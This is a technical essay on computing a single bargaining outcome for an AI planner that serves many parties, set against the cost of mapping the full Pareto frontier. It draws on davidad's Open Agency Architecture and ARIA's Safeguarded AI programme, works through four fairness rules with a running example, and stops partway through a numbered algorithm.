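# Computing one aggregate AI policy for many parties instead of the full Pareto frontier

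## Parties, policies and the four rules for choosing one

An AI system that acts for many people at once, such as a controller for a national power grid or a planner for a drug supply chain, usually has to trade one group's interests against another's. Its designers can compute the full Pareto frontier, which is the set of policies that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off, and then choose one. Or they can agree on a rule first, such as maximizing the total benefit, and compute only the policy it selects. The computation needed for the first approach can grow exponentially with the number of parties, while for the second it grows slowly. But parties who see only one proposal don't see the alternatives they gave up for it.

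### The bargaining solver

The question comes up in concrete form in a 2022 proposal by the software engineer David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketches a way to build powerful AI safely from many separate components rather than one all-purpose agent. Some components build a formal model of the world under human supervision. Others help stakeholders write down what they want in the language of that model. A reinforcement-learning component, which learns by trial and error inside the model, then searches for policies that do well.

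The "bargaining solver" then calculates how much utility each stakeholder would get from each candidate policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. It uses random numbers from a source anyone can check, such as the public service drand, because a coin toss between two policies is sometimes the fairest deal available, and the loser will accept the toss more readily if nobody could have rigged it. The stakeholders review the result before anyone deploys it.

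The solver in this design chooses from policies that the learning component has already found under "various weightings" of the stakeholders' specifications. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), a longer explanation that davidad proofread, describes the same order, in which the system generates multiple policies, calculates each stakeholder's expected utility from each of them, and only then bargains. So the design includes a rough, partial map of the frontier. Someone must choose how many weightings to try, and the final bargain can't be better than the candidates, or lotteries among them, allow. If the solver will apply a known rule anyway, it's natural to ask why it shouldn't search for that rule's policy directly.

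Kolly and Segerie also raise a problem that no solver can fix. The plan relies on a political bargain, where other plans rely on a correct statement of human values. People would have to agree on who the stakeholders are, which might include countries, religions, companies or people not yet born. They would also have to agree on who represents each stakeholder, how much weight each one gets, and how to measure what each stands to gain or lose. Every rule below takes these decisions as inputs.

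### ARIA's programme

In March 2024 davidad added a note to the proposal calling it largely outdated and pointing readers to Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general approach behind the programme, which has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable; for a self-driving car, it might cap the probability of a collision. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

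Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to determine the acceptable level of risk, where possible. But even after people agree on a level, many policies can pass the same check, and passing gives no reason to prefer one to another. Bargaining is a way to choose among the policies that pass.

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. On 15 October 2024 it invited proposals on the social and political side of the work, offering £3.4 million for two to six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call listed "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the open problems. ARIA wanted methods for cases where stakeholders have irreconcilable differences in their goals, preferences and tolerance for risk. One example was a framework that would explore the Pareto frontier with multi-objective reinforcement learning (learning with several rewards at once) and then find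 one policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations". ARIA funded six teams. According to its *Safeguarded AI* list, Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads a project on aggregating safety preferences with tools from social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions.

The programme has since changed its focus. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier AI models had improved faster than expected. Paying a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the programme no longer seemed worth much, since ordinary models would probably gain the same abilities soon. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from that work to general tools for mathematical modelling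 and proof. Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

Cybersecurity is now the first application of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which is due to end in late 2027. As of November 2026 the programme has two technical areas, tooling and applications, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million in funding for eight new cybersecurity projects. Ammann still includes quantitative bargaining solutions among the programme's concerns, including for cases where information about people's preferences is incomplete. But the call that funded such research has closed, and the open funding on ARIA's *Funded projects* page in September 2026 was for cybersecurity. These changes don't affect the mathematics of the bargaining problem, which applies to any planner that serves several parties.

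### What a policy gives each party

The standard model for this kind of planning is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of S possible states of the world, A actions the AI can take, the probability of moving from any state to any other after each action, and rewards. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses a version with n parties, which share the same states, actions and probabilities but each have their own reward function. In a power grid, a state might be the current demand and weather, and an action might be an order to a power station. Households, factories and the grid operator would attach different rewards to the same order in the same state.

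A policy specifies what the AI does in each state, possibly at random. A party's utility from a policy is its expected long-run reward, either averaged per step or discounted so that later rewards count for less. The policy's utility vector lists the utilities of all n parties. The four rules below use only this vector to choose a policy, so two policies with the same vector are interchangeable under all four.

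Policies are awkward to optimize over directly, because an action now changes which states come up later. Researchers get around this with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Let z stand for such a pair, x(z) for the share of time the policy spends there, and rᵢ(z) for party i's reward there. Party i's utility is then

uᵢ = Σ x(z) · rᵢ(z), summed over all S × A pairs.

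Suppose that a policy cuts power to the factories during peak demand 2% of the time, and that each such step costs the factories 50 points. That pair contributes −1 to the factories' utility. The complicated effects of actions on later states are already inside x, so what remains is multiplication and addition. (If later rewards count for less, later visits count for less in x too.)

A list of shares is possible only if no share is negative and, for each state, the time the policy spends there matches the time flowing in from the starting conditions and from other states. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Any point in the polytope can also be turned back into a policy by having the AI take each action in a state in proportion to that action's share of the time there.

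*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the polytope is the convex hull of the points that belong to deterministic policies, which never randomize. It consists of these points and all their weighted averages, and has at most S(A − 1) dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than a million deterministic policies, but the polytope has at most 30 dimensions. Finding the best policy for one reward function is an ordinary linear program over the polytope, so a planner doesn't have to check the policies one at a time. One run of a planner for a single reward function is a solver call, the natural unit for comparing how much computation different methods need. Such a planner can serve several parties if each party's reward is multiplied by a nonnegative party weight and the results are added, which turns n rewards into one.

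The feasible set is the set of all utility vectors that some allowed policy can produce. It has only n dimensions, however many states there are. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, for planning over a fixed number of steps, this set is also a convex polytope, because the formula above is linear. Convexity means that every point on the line segment between two feasible vectors is also feasible.

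A lottery, which is a random choice among policies with fixed probabilities, reaches those in-between points. A 50–50 lottery between two policies gives each party the average of its two utilities. When all randomized policies are available, lotteries add nothing, because some single policy has the same averaged occupancy measure. They matter much more when the developers may deploy only policies from a short verified list. A lottery over that list meets the restriction because it always selects a verified policy.

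The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where no party can gain without another losing. Two reference points help locate a fair choice on it. The disagreement point, δ, gives each party's utility if they don't agree on a policy. The ideal point, I, gives the highest utility each party could achieve, considered separately. The ideal point is almost always out of reach, because the best policy for one party is usually not the best for another.

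### The four rules

Party i's gain over disagreement is gᵢ = uᵢ − δᵢ. The four rules choose as follows, and the last three are limited to outcomes that leave no party worse off than disagreement.

- The utilitarian solution maximizes w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where the party weights wᵢ are all 1 unless someone has a reason to set them differently.
- The egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest of the gains g₁, g₂, …, gₙ.
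- The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximizes the product g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives every party gᵢ = s(Iᵢ − δᵢ), with the common share s as large as possible.

The main philosophical difference between the rules is whether they treat one party's utility as comparable with another's. Utility has no natural unit. Alamdari and colleagues point out that doubling a party's reward function, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change that party's own best policy. Someone who infers a party's rewards from its behaviour therefore can't tell the original from the doubled version. But doubling one party's rewards can change which policy has the largest sum of utilities across the parties.

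The utilitarian solution needs the parties' utilities to share a common unit, so that one point is worth as much for one party as for another, unless the weights convert between units. It doesn't need a common zero, because adding a constant to one party's utility changes every policy's score by the same amount. The egalitarian solution also needs a common unit, because it compares the sizes of the parties' gains. It doesn't need a common zero either, because it measures those gains from the disagreement point.

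The Nash solution needs neither. The version here multiplies the parties' gains over a disagreement point, so doubling one party's utilities doubles the product for every policy, and the same policy still comes first. Adding a constant to one party's utilities has no effect either, because it cancels when the disagreement utility is subtracted. Alamdari and colleagues put Nash welfare among the methods that depend on how the parties scale their rewards. They are right about a product of raw utilities, where adding a constant to one party's utilities can change which policy comes first.

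The units also cancel in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it divides each party's gain by that party's largest possible gain. But it still compares the parties, since it treats 40% of one party's best case as equivalent to 40% of another's, even if one best case is a slightly shorter commute and the other is a cure for a disease. One could describe it as the egalitarian solution applied to utilities rescaled so that every party's disagreement utility is 0 and its best case is 1. Whether that rescaling is fair is a moral question, and a party with modest ambitions might answer it differently from one with enormous ambitions.

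Alamdari and colleagues prefer to ignore the sizes of utilities and adapt voting rules. They rank a policy for each party by the fraction of the occupancy polytope that the party likes less than that policy. This makes the parties' units of utility irrelevant, but some of the resulting rules are computationally hard. The four rules in this section use the sizes of utilities.

### A running example

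Three parties, A, B and C, have to agree on a policy for an AI system. If they don't agree, nobody gains anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0). Four policies have passed verification, and the parties may also agree on any lottery among them.

| Policy | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| d | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Policies a, b and c each serve only one party, while d is a compromise. The ideal point is (12, 6, 4), and no lottery comes close to it. On a three-dimensional plot, the Pareto frontier is shaped like a low tent, with three flat triangles that meet at d and have a, b and c at their outer corners.

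Each of the four rules gives a different point on the tent. The next table shows the outcomes and the quantity each rule is based on. "Lowest share" means the smallest fraction of its best case that any party receives.

| Rule | Utilities of A, B, C | Sum | Lowest gain | Product | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (12, 0, 0) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Egalitarian | (2.14, 2.14, 2.14) | 6.43 | 2.14 | 9.84 | 18% |
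| Nash | (4.44, 2.67, 1.33) | 8.44 | 1.33 | 15.80 | 33% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4.5, 2.25, 1.5) | 8.25 | 1.5 | 15.19 | 37.5% |

The utilitarian solution gives everything to party A, but this result depends heavily on the units. If party A had reported the same preferences on a scale half as large, policy a would be worth 6 to A and policy d would be worth 2.5. Policy d would then have the highest sum, 6.5, and all three parties would get something. The egalitarian outcome would also change, to (3.79, 1.89, 1.89) in the original units. Reporting smaller numbers would therefore help party A under the egalitarian rule and hurt it under the utilitarian rule. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes would not change.

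The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are close together here, and both are near d. Party B does better under Nash, with 2.67 against 2.25, while A and C do slightly better under Kalai–Smorodinsky. With numbers this close, parties in a real negotiation might not care much which of the two they used, but they would care a great deal about the choice between either of them and the utilitarian solution, at least if party B or party C had a say.

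The example also shows why it matters who counts as a party. Suppose party C consists of two organizations with identical interests, and they ask for separate seats. Party C's gain then enters the Nash product twice, and the outcome moves from (4.44, 2.67, 1.33) to (3.33, 2, 2), so both organizations benefit from the split. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes don't change, because those rules compare the parties' gains and the two organizations always have the same gain. The utilitarian sum would also count C's utility twice, but here policy a would still win, with 12 against 10 for policy d, the runner-up among the four.

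## What it costs to map the whole frontier

The frontier in the running example has four corners, so you could draw it by hand. A planner for a power grid has far more policies to choose from, and the computation needed to map its frontier depends on what the map has to contain. The map could list every efficient deterministic policy. It could give the exact surface of the feasible set, including all lotteries between policies. Or it could be a sample of policies that comes within some tolerance, say 10%, of every point on that surface.

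Researchers call all of these the "Pareto frontier" or "Pareto front", which makes claims about how much computation it takes hard to compare. The list can double in length with each extra state in the model, even with only two parties. The surface and the sample are much more manageable for two or three parties, but their worst-case size grows exponentially with the number of parties.

### Listing every efficient policy

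Suppose an AI system makes three decisions in a row for two parties. The decisions are worth 1, 2 and 4 points, and each time the AI must give all the points to one party. It can do this in eight ways, which give the outcomes (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on to (7, 0). Every outcome adds up to 7, so neither party can gain without the other losing, and all eight policies are Pareto efficient.

*Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) gives the general version, adapted from a 1979 paper on path problems. With N decisions, each worth twice as much as the one before, the AI has 2^N deterministic policies. Each produces a different pair of utilities (x, y), and all the pairs lie on the line x + y = 2^N − 1, so every policy is efficient. Twenty decisions give 1,048,576 policies, and thirty give more than a billion.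 Any algorithm that lists them all takes exponential time, because the list itself is exponentially long.

If the parties accept lotteries, this example needs only the two policies that give everything to one party. All the outcomes lie on the line segment between these two extremes, so a lottery between them can match any outcome on average. With 20 decisions, the two policies replace about a million. For instance, the parties can get (400,000, 648,575) on average by giving everything to the first party with a probability of about 38% and to the second party otherwise.

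Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show that this holds more generally. If randomization is allowed, the planner needs only a "convex coverage set", which contains a best deterministic policy for every choice of party weights. Mixtures of those policies supply the rest of the frontier. But if the parties insist on a deterministic policy and their rule isn't a weighted sum, the planner may need the long list. Even checking whether some deterministic policy improves on a given utility vector is NP-hard, as Perny and colleagues note, while the same check for randomized policies is a linear program. So the publicly verifiable coin tosses in davidad's proposal can save computation as well as make deals fairer.

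### Tracing the exact surface

With lotteries, the frontier consists of flat faces that meet at corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, trace this surface by moving from corner to corner:

1. Choose any positive party weights and run an ordinary planner once. The result is a policy at one corner of the frontier.
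2. Evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from this one in a single state. There are S(A − 1) of them. Discard any that are worse than another for some party and better for none.
3. Find the flat faces that touch the corner, using only the corner and its remaining neighbours.
4. Keep the faces that belong to the frontier, and put any new corners on them in a queue.
5. Take the next corner from the queue and go back to step 2, until the queue is empty.

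The running example shows how the test in step 4 works. With party weights of 1, 2 and 1, policies a, b and d each score 12 and c scores 4, so no lottery can score more than 12. Every point on the triangle between a, b and d scores exactly 12. Because all the weights are positive, any outcome that was better than one of these points for one party and no worse for the others would score more than 12. No such outcome exists, so the whole triangle is on the frontier. When a face fails this test, some of its edges may still pass, so the algorithm checks them separately.

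Li and colleagues prove that two policies at opposite ends of an edge of the frontier differ in only one state-action pair, so the search only has to check each corner's neighbours. In the previous section's model with 10 states and 4 actions, that means checking 30 policies per corner instead of more than a million in total. They also prove that the frontier is connected, so the search can reach all of it.

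The one-pair rule has exceptions, but a model with randomly chosen rewards and transition probabilities has zero probability of being one. The doubling example is an exception because every decision in it trades points between the parties at exactly the same rate. The whole frontier is therefore a single edge, and the policies at its ends differ in every decision.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends the geometry to long-run averages, where later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Luo and Pappas assume that the system settles into a single recurring set of states under any policy. The policies at neighbouring corners again differ in one state. To reach a point on the edge between them, the AI has to randomize only in that state, and the paper gives a formula for the probability.

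Luo and Pappas apply this to a sensor that has to balance the accuracy of a remote estimate against how often it transmits. The efficient deterministic policies all transmit once the last update reaches a threshold age, and neighbouring corners of the frontier have neighbouring thresholds, so they could draw the entire frontier without running a planner. This is about as easy as the problem gets, because there are only two objectives, which makes the frontier a chain of line segments, and the form of the best policies was already known. *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2025), which also constructs an exact two-objective frontier from its corners, calls the general two-objective problem "a nontrivial task".

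For three objectives, the measurements are fairly encouraging. Li and colleagues compared their search with a brute-force method on models with 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions. Their search found every face of the frontier, while the brute-force method's running time grew exponentially with the number of actions. In larger models, with 10 to 50 states (S) and 10 to 20 actions (A), the number of corners grew roughly in proportion to S³A. The largest of these models has about 10^65 deterministic policies, but only a few thousand are corners.

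Li and colleagues' search needs only one solver call, but it has to evaluate S(A − 1) neighbours at every corner. The older method they compare it with, optimistic linear support, makes a solver call for every corner. By their worst-case formulas, evaluating the neighbours takes at least as long as a solver call whenever the model has at least as many states as actions. The time saved comes mostly from geometry, since the older method also has to work out which party weights to try next, and this becomes slow. In tests with four objectives, the new search was much faster.

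Li and colleagues report running times for three and four objectives, but not for ten. A simple calculation gives some idea of what happens with more. Suppose again that there are 20 decisions in a row, but that each one offers two options with arbitrary rewards for the parties. With two parties, as one party's share of the weight rises from 0 to 1, each decision switches from one option to the other at most once, so at most 21 different policies are optimal along the way.

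With three parties, the possible weights form a triangle, and each decision switches along a straight line across it. Twenty lines can cut a triangle into at most 211 pieces, and each piece has its own best policy. In general, the maximum number of corners for n parties is

C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, n − 1),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of 20. That comes to 1,351 corners for four parties and 431,910 for ten. With 21 parties, every one of the 1,048,576 policies can be a corner. These are maximums, and parties with similar interests would produce fewer corners, but the decisions are the same throughout and only the number of parties has changed.

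The work at each corner also grows with the number of parties, n. Step 3 computes part of a convex hull, and the standard worst-case formula that Li and colleagues cite includes a term that raises the number of neighbours to a power of about n/2. With 100 neighbours left after step 2, the formula gives 5,000 steps for four parties, 83 million for ten and 28 trillion for twenty.

The parties will use only one point on the frontier, even if they map all of it. Luo and Pappas's argument implies that, with n parties, any point on the frontier is a mixture of at most n deterministic policies. Ten parties might compute a frontier with hundreds of thousands of corners, each corresponding to a deterministic policy, and then choose a point that mixes at most ten of those policies.

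### Settling for an approximation

Nobody needs exact utilities, so an approximate frontier is enough. A set of policies covers the frontier within 10% if, for every efficient outcome, it contains a policy whose utilities, when raised by 10%, are at least as high for every party. The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 2000 that reasonably small sets of this kind exist for a very wide range of problems. Perny and colleagues explain the proof with a grid.

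Suppose all utilities lie between 1 and 100, and each party's scale is split into bands whose top is 10% higher than their bottom: 1 to 1.1, 1.1 to 1.21, and so on. Reaching 100 takes 49 bands. With n parties, the bands divide the space of outcomes into 49ⁿ boxes. Two outcomes in the same box are within 10% of each other for every party, so one policy per box is enough. Among boxes that differ only in the last party's band, a policy from the highest one that contains an outcome also covers the rest, so at most 49^(n−1) policies are needed: 49 for two parties, 2,401 for three and about 1.6 quadrillion for ten.

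The number of bands is log K / log(1 + ε), rounded up, where ε is the tolerance and K is the ratio of the highest utility to the lowest. Because of the logarithm, the number of bands grows slowly as the range of utilities widens. In the doubling example with 20 decisions, Perny and colleagues calculate that 146 policies cover the million efficient ones within 10%. Halving the tolerance roughly doubles the number of bands, which is tolerable for two parties but multiplies the bound by about 500 for ten.

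Theorists call this result a polynomial-time approximation because the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. But *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) states that the theorem applies to a constant number of objectives. The number of parties is in the exponent of the running time, so the time is no longer polynomial if that number can grow.

To fill in the grid, a planner must check for each box whether some policy gives every party at least a certain amount of utility. This is easy when policies can be randomized. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) studies the problem for long-run averages, sometimes with extra guarantees about the risk of bad results. In all but one version of the problem, its algorithms check a given utility vector in time polynomial in the size of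 the model and the number of objectives. Its method for approximating the whole frontier still takes time exponential in the number of objectives, because it requires so many of these checks. A planner that needs only one point may need far fewer.

The same exponent appears outside bargaining. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) describes it for multiobjective problems in general. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) uses an approximate frontier to plan for people who don't weigh gains, losses and probabilities the way standard theory assumes. Its method takes time exponential in the number of possible outcomes. That's acceptable there because the number of outcomes is usually small, but the number of parties with a stake in a national power grid might be large.

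The grid bound can greatly overestimate how many policies are needed. Perny and colleagues tested a two-party variant of the doubling example with about a billion efficient policies. At a tolerance of 10%, their grid method kept 194 policies, but the smallest cover had 8. For two objectives, a simple greedy procedure finds the smallest cover. For three or more, *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* reports that no general method based on these box-by-box questions can guarantee a cover within any constant factor of the smallest.

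Perny and colleagues also timed the approximation on random models with 50 states, 5 actions and three objectives. A method that first approximated the whole frontier and then picked out the fair outcomes took 266 seconds at a tolerance of 5% and 102 seconds at 20%, with most of that time spent on the frontier. Fairness here requires only that a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one counts as an improvement if it narrows the gap, so (10, 10) beats (14, 6).

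Searching for the fair outcomes directly cut the times to 5.4 and 4.2 seconds. The hardware is old, so the ratio matters more than the times themselves. The parties would save 96% to 98% of the computing time by agreeing in advance on one modest principle, without having to agree on a complete rule. They would need a common unit of utility, though, because the principle compares one party's points with another's.

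Machine learning can handle somewhat more objectives, but without the guarantee. In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2025) train policies for problems with up to nine objectives and get better results than earlier methods. They score a set of policies partly by its hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that the set matches or beats. A higher score means a better set, but the parties can't tell from it how far the set is from the true frontier, or whether the set is missing the part they would have wanted.

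### Trying a grid of party weights

A simpler way to sample the frontier is to run an ordinary planner many times with different party weights, much as davidad's proposal does with its "various weightings". If the weights must add up to 1 and the designers try every combination in steps of one tenth, there are C(n + 9, 10) ways to divide the ten tenths among n parties, and each needs its own run. The table assumes that each run takes one second.

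| Parties | Weightings to try | Weightings that give every party some weight | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 36 | about a minute |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 | 26 hours |
| 20 | 20,030,010 | 0 | 232 days |

The third column may show the more serious problem. With ten parties, equal weights are the only combination on the grid that gives every party some weight. With 20 parties, every combination gives at least ten of them zero weight, so the planner would run for most of a year without once taking all the parties into account. Steps of one twentieth would add just one combination that includes everyone, equal weights, and would require 69 billion solver calls.

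A grid that looks fine enough can still nearly miss an important policy. In the running example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both include the compromise d in their lotteries. But of the 66 weightings, only (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) makes d the outright winner. It ties with a at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the other 64 favour a, b or c. On a coarser grid, with steps of 0.25, d would never win outright.

Many of the solver calls are also redundant. In one version of Luo and Pappas's sensor problem, a single policy is optimal for every transmission price between 108.7 and 178.1, so solving for several prices in that range gives the same policy each time. An exact method avoids these redundant calls, but it still has to compute every corner of the frontier.

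Mapping the whole frontier can still be worthwhile when there are few objectives. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must balance travel times against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes every day. Computing a new policy each morning might take too long, so the operator can compute a set of policies in advance and pick the best one for each day's price. With two objectives, the set is likely to be small, and the operator will use many of the policies in it. Parties who have settled on one rule and one set of utilities will use only one policy from the set.

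### When the policies are already on a list

The exponential growth disappears if the parties have to choose from a fixed menu of m policies and can't use lotteries. The frontier then has at most m points. With n parties, a computer can find it by comparing every policy with every other, party by party, in about n × m² steps, so doubling the number of parties only doubles the work. For 1,000 policies and 20 parties that's 20 million steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

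The bargaining solver in davidad's proposal is close to this situation, because it chooses from policies that another component has already found. If the developers also have to verify each policy before anyone uses it, the list will probably be short, and almost all of the work will go into producing it. Skipping the frontier would then save very little work in comparing the policies.

With many parties, the frontier of a menu may not narrow the choice much. Suppose the parties' utilities for 1,000 policies are random and unrelated. With three parties, about 29 policies will be efficient on average, a manageable shortlist. With 20 parties, the chance that a given policy is better than another for everybody is about one in a million, so on average fewer than one of the 1,000 policies is eliminated. Real parties usually share some interests, which would eliminate more. But if 20 parties have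 really different aims, their frontier could easily be the whole menu.

Allowing lotteries over the menu makes the frontier harder to map. It still has at most m corners, but the number of flat faces between them can grow exponentially with the number of parties. A planner that only needs the lottery chosen by a particular rule can ignore the faces and work directly with the m utility vectors.

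## The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions: fixed weights and adjusted weights

With a short menu of policies, a computer can apply the utilitarian rule by adding up each row of a table. A full MDP has far too many policies to list in a table, but finding the utilitarian solution still takes about as much computation as planning for one party. The egalitarian solution takes more because nobody knows in advance which party weights would most help the worst-off party. A planner can find good enough weights in a few hundred solver calls for ten parties and a few thousand for a million.

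### Adding the rewards together

In terms of the occupancy measure x, the weighted sum of all n utilities is

w₁ Σ x(z) · r₁(z) + … + wₙ Σ x(z) · rₙ(z) = Σ x(z) · [w₁r₁(z) + … + wₙrₙ(z)].

The bracketed term gives one number for each state-action pair, so it is an ordinary reward function. Any planner that can find the best policy for one party can therefore find the utilitarian policy in a single call, with no changes to the planner.

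The number of parties affects only the sum inside the brackets. A model with 20 states and 4 actions has 80 state-action pairs, so combining the rewards takes 800 multiplications for ten parties and 80 million for a million parties. A laptop can do either in less than a second.

After that, the work depends only on the model. This model has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) notes that computing the polytope from such policies would mean evaluating all A^S of them. The linear program has 80 variables, one for each state-action pair, and 20 equations that balance the time flowing into and out of each state. An extra state multiplies the number of policies by four but adds only four variables and one equation to the linear program.

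The drawback of fixed weights is that the designers have to choose them before they know what each party will get. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon et al., 2024) points out that weights that looked sensible can leave a party with very little, and that whether this happens depends on the shape of the feasible set, which nobody knows beforehand. In the running example, equal weights give party A 12 points and the others nothing.

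Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences into one reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF maximizes a different quantity from the utilitarian method, though the two look similar. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

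The Borda score ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose six out of ten people prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 point, and the other four prefer Y by 5 points. Y has the larger total benefit, 20 points against 6, but X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward.

### Asking a sample of the parties

Collecting a million reward functions is difficult, even though adding them up is easy. The utilitarian rule depends only on their average, so a random sample of parties is often enough.

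Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. For any one policy, the chance that the average over k randomly chosen parties is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2kε²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The planner will pick whichever policy looks best, so the averages have to be accurate for all A^S deterministic policies at once. To keep the total chance of failure below p, it's enough to sample

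k = ln(2A^S / p) / (2ε²) parties.

With 20 states, 4 actions, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, k is about 6,600. If every average is within 0.05 of the truth, the policy that looks best in the sample is at most 0.1 worse than the true best. k doesn't depend on the size of the population, so 6,600 parties are enough for a city or the whole world. If the parties have unequal weights, the designers can sample each party in proportion to its weight.

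The limit on utilities is important because a sample can miss a party with a very large loss. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, a policy would give 9,999 parties 1 point each and take 100,000 points from the last one. The policy does far more harm than good, but a sample of 1,000 parties has a 90% chance of missing the one that loses. The sample also has to be random, and the people who rate answers for AI companies usually aren't chosen at random. Halpern and colleagues list generalizing from a small group of annotators to the wider population of users as one of the things a learned reward has to get right.

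### The egalitarian linear program

The smallest of n gains isn't a weighted sum, so the designers can't turn it into a single reward in advance. They can still write it as a linear program by adding one variable, c, for the gain that every party is guaranteed:

maximize c, subject to Σ x(z) · rᵢ(z) − δᵢ ≥ c for every party i,

where x must also be a possible occupancy measure. Park and colleagues use this formulation with disagreement utilities of zero. Compared with the utilitarian program, it has one extra variable and n extra constraints. For ten parties and the 20-state model, that makes 81 variables, 20 equations and 10 inequalities, which standard software solves almost instantly. The program grows in proportion to the number of parties, while the frontier can grow exponentially.

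When the parties choose a lottery over a menu, the probabilities of the policies replace the occupancy measure. The running example becomes

maximize c, subject to 12pₐ + 5p_d ≥ c, 6p_b + 3p_d ≥ c and 4p_c + p_d ≥ c,

where the four probabilities add up to 1. The solution is to choose policy b with probability 1/7, and c and d with probability 3/7 each. Party A then gets 5 × 3/7 = 15/7, and the same sum for B and C also comes to 15/7, or about 2.14.

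The proof that no lottery does better uses party weights that add up to 1. For any such weights, the lowest gain is at most the weighted average of the gains, which is at most the highest weighted average a planner can find. That maximum is therefore an upper limit on what the worst-off party can get, and the aim is to find the weights that make it lowest.

The lottery uses b, c and d, so look for weights that give all three the same score, v:

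- Policy b scores 6w_B, so w_B = v/6.
- Policy c scores 4w_C, so w_C = v/4.
- Policy d scores 5w_A + 3w_B + w_C, which leaves 5w_A = v/4 and w_A = v/20.

The weights add up to 28v/60 and must add up to 1, so v = 60/28 = 15/7. The weights are therefore (3/28, 10/28, 15/28). Policy a scores only 9/7 with these weights, so no lottery can score above 15/7, and none can give all three parties more than that.

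This works for any MDP. Park and colleagues prove that the lowest upper limit always equals the egalitarian value. They also prove that the limit is a convex function of the weights, so a search that keeps lowering it can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The final weights reduce the planner's n-party problem to one with a single reward.

Even with the right weights, a planner may not return the egalitarian policy. With weights of (3/28, 10/28, 15/28), it may return b, c or d, because all three have the same score. If it returns b, parties A and C get nothing. Park and colleagues give a simpler case, with one state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) to two parties. The best weights are equal, and a planner that uses them picks one of the first two actions every time, which leaves one party with zero. A coin toss between those two actions would give each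 party 1.5 on average. Park and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for randomness to the planner's objective. As the bonus shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches a 50–50 coin toss.

The egalitarian rule can also choose a policy that gives some parties less than they could get at no loss to the others. If no policy can raise one party's gain above 1, the linear program scores (1, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 9) equally. A second linear program fixes this by maximizing the sum of the gains while keeping each one at or above c.

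### Raising the weights of the parties doing badly

The linear program needs a written-out model small enough for the software to handle. Many planners don't work that way, but any planner that accepts a reward function can solve the egalitarian problem by repetition. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, gave an early version for MDPs. They were interested in learning from an expert whose reward function is unknown, and treated the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the least favourable weights for k features of the reward. With parties in place of features and no expert, a case they also cover, this is the egalitarian problem:

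1. Give every party the same weight, 1/n.
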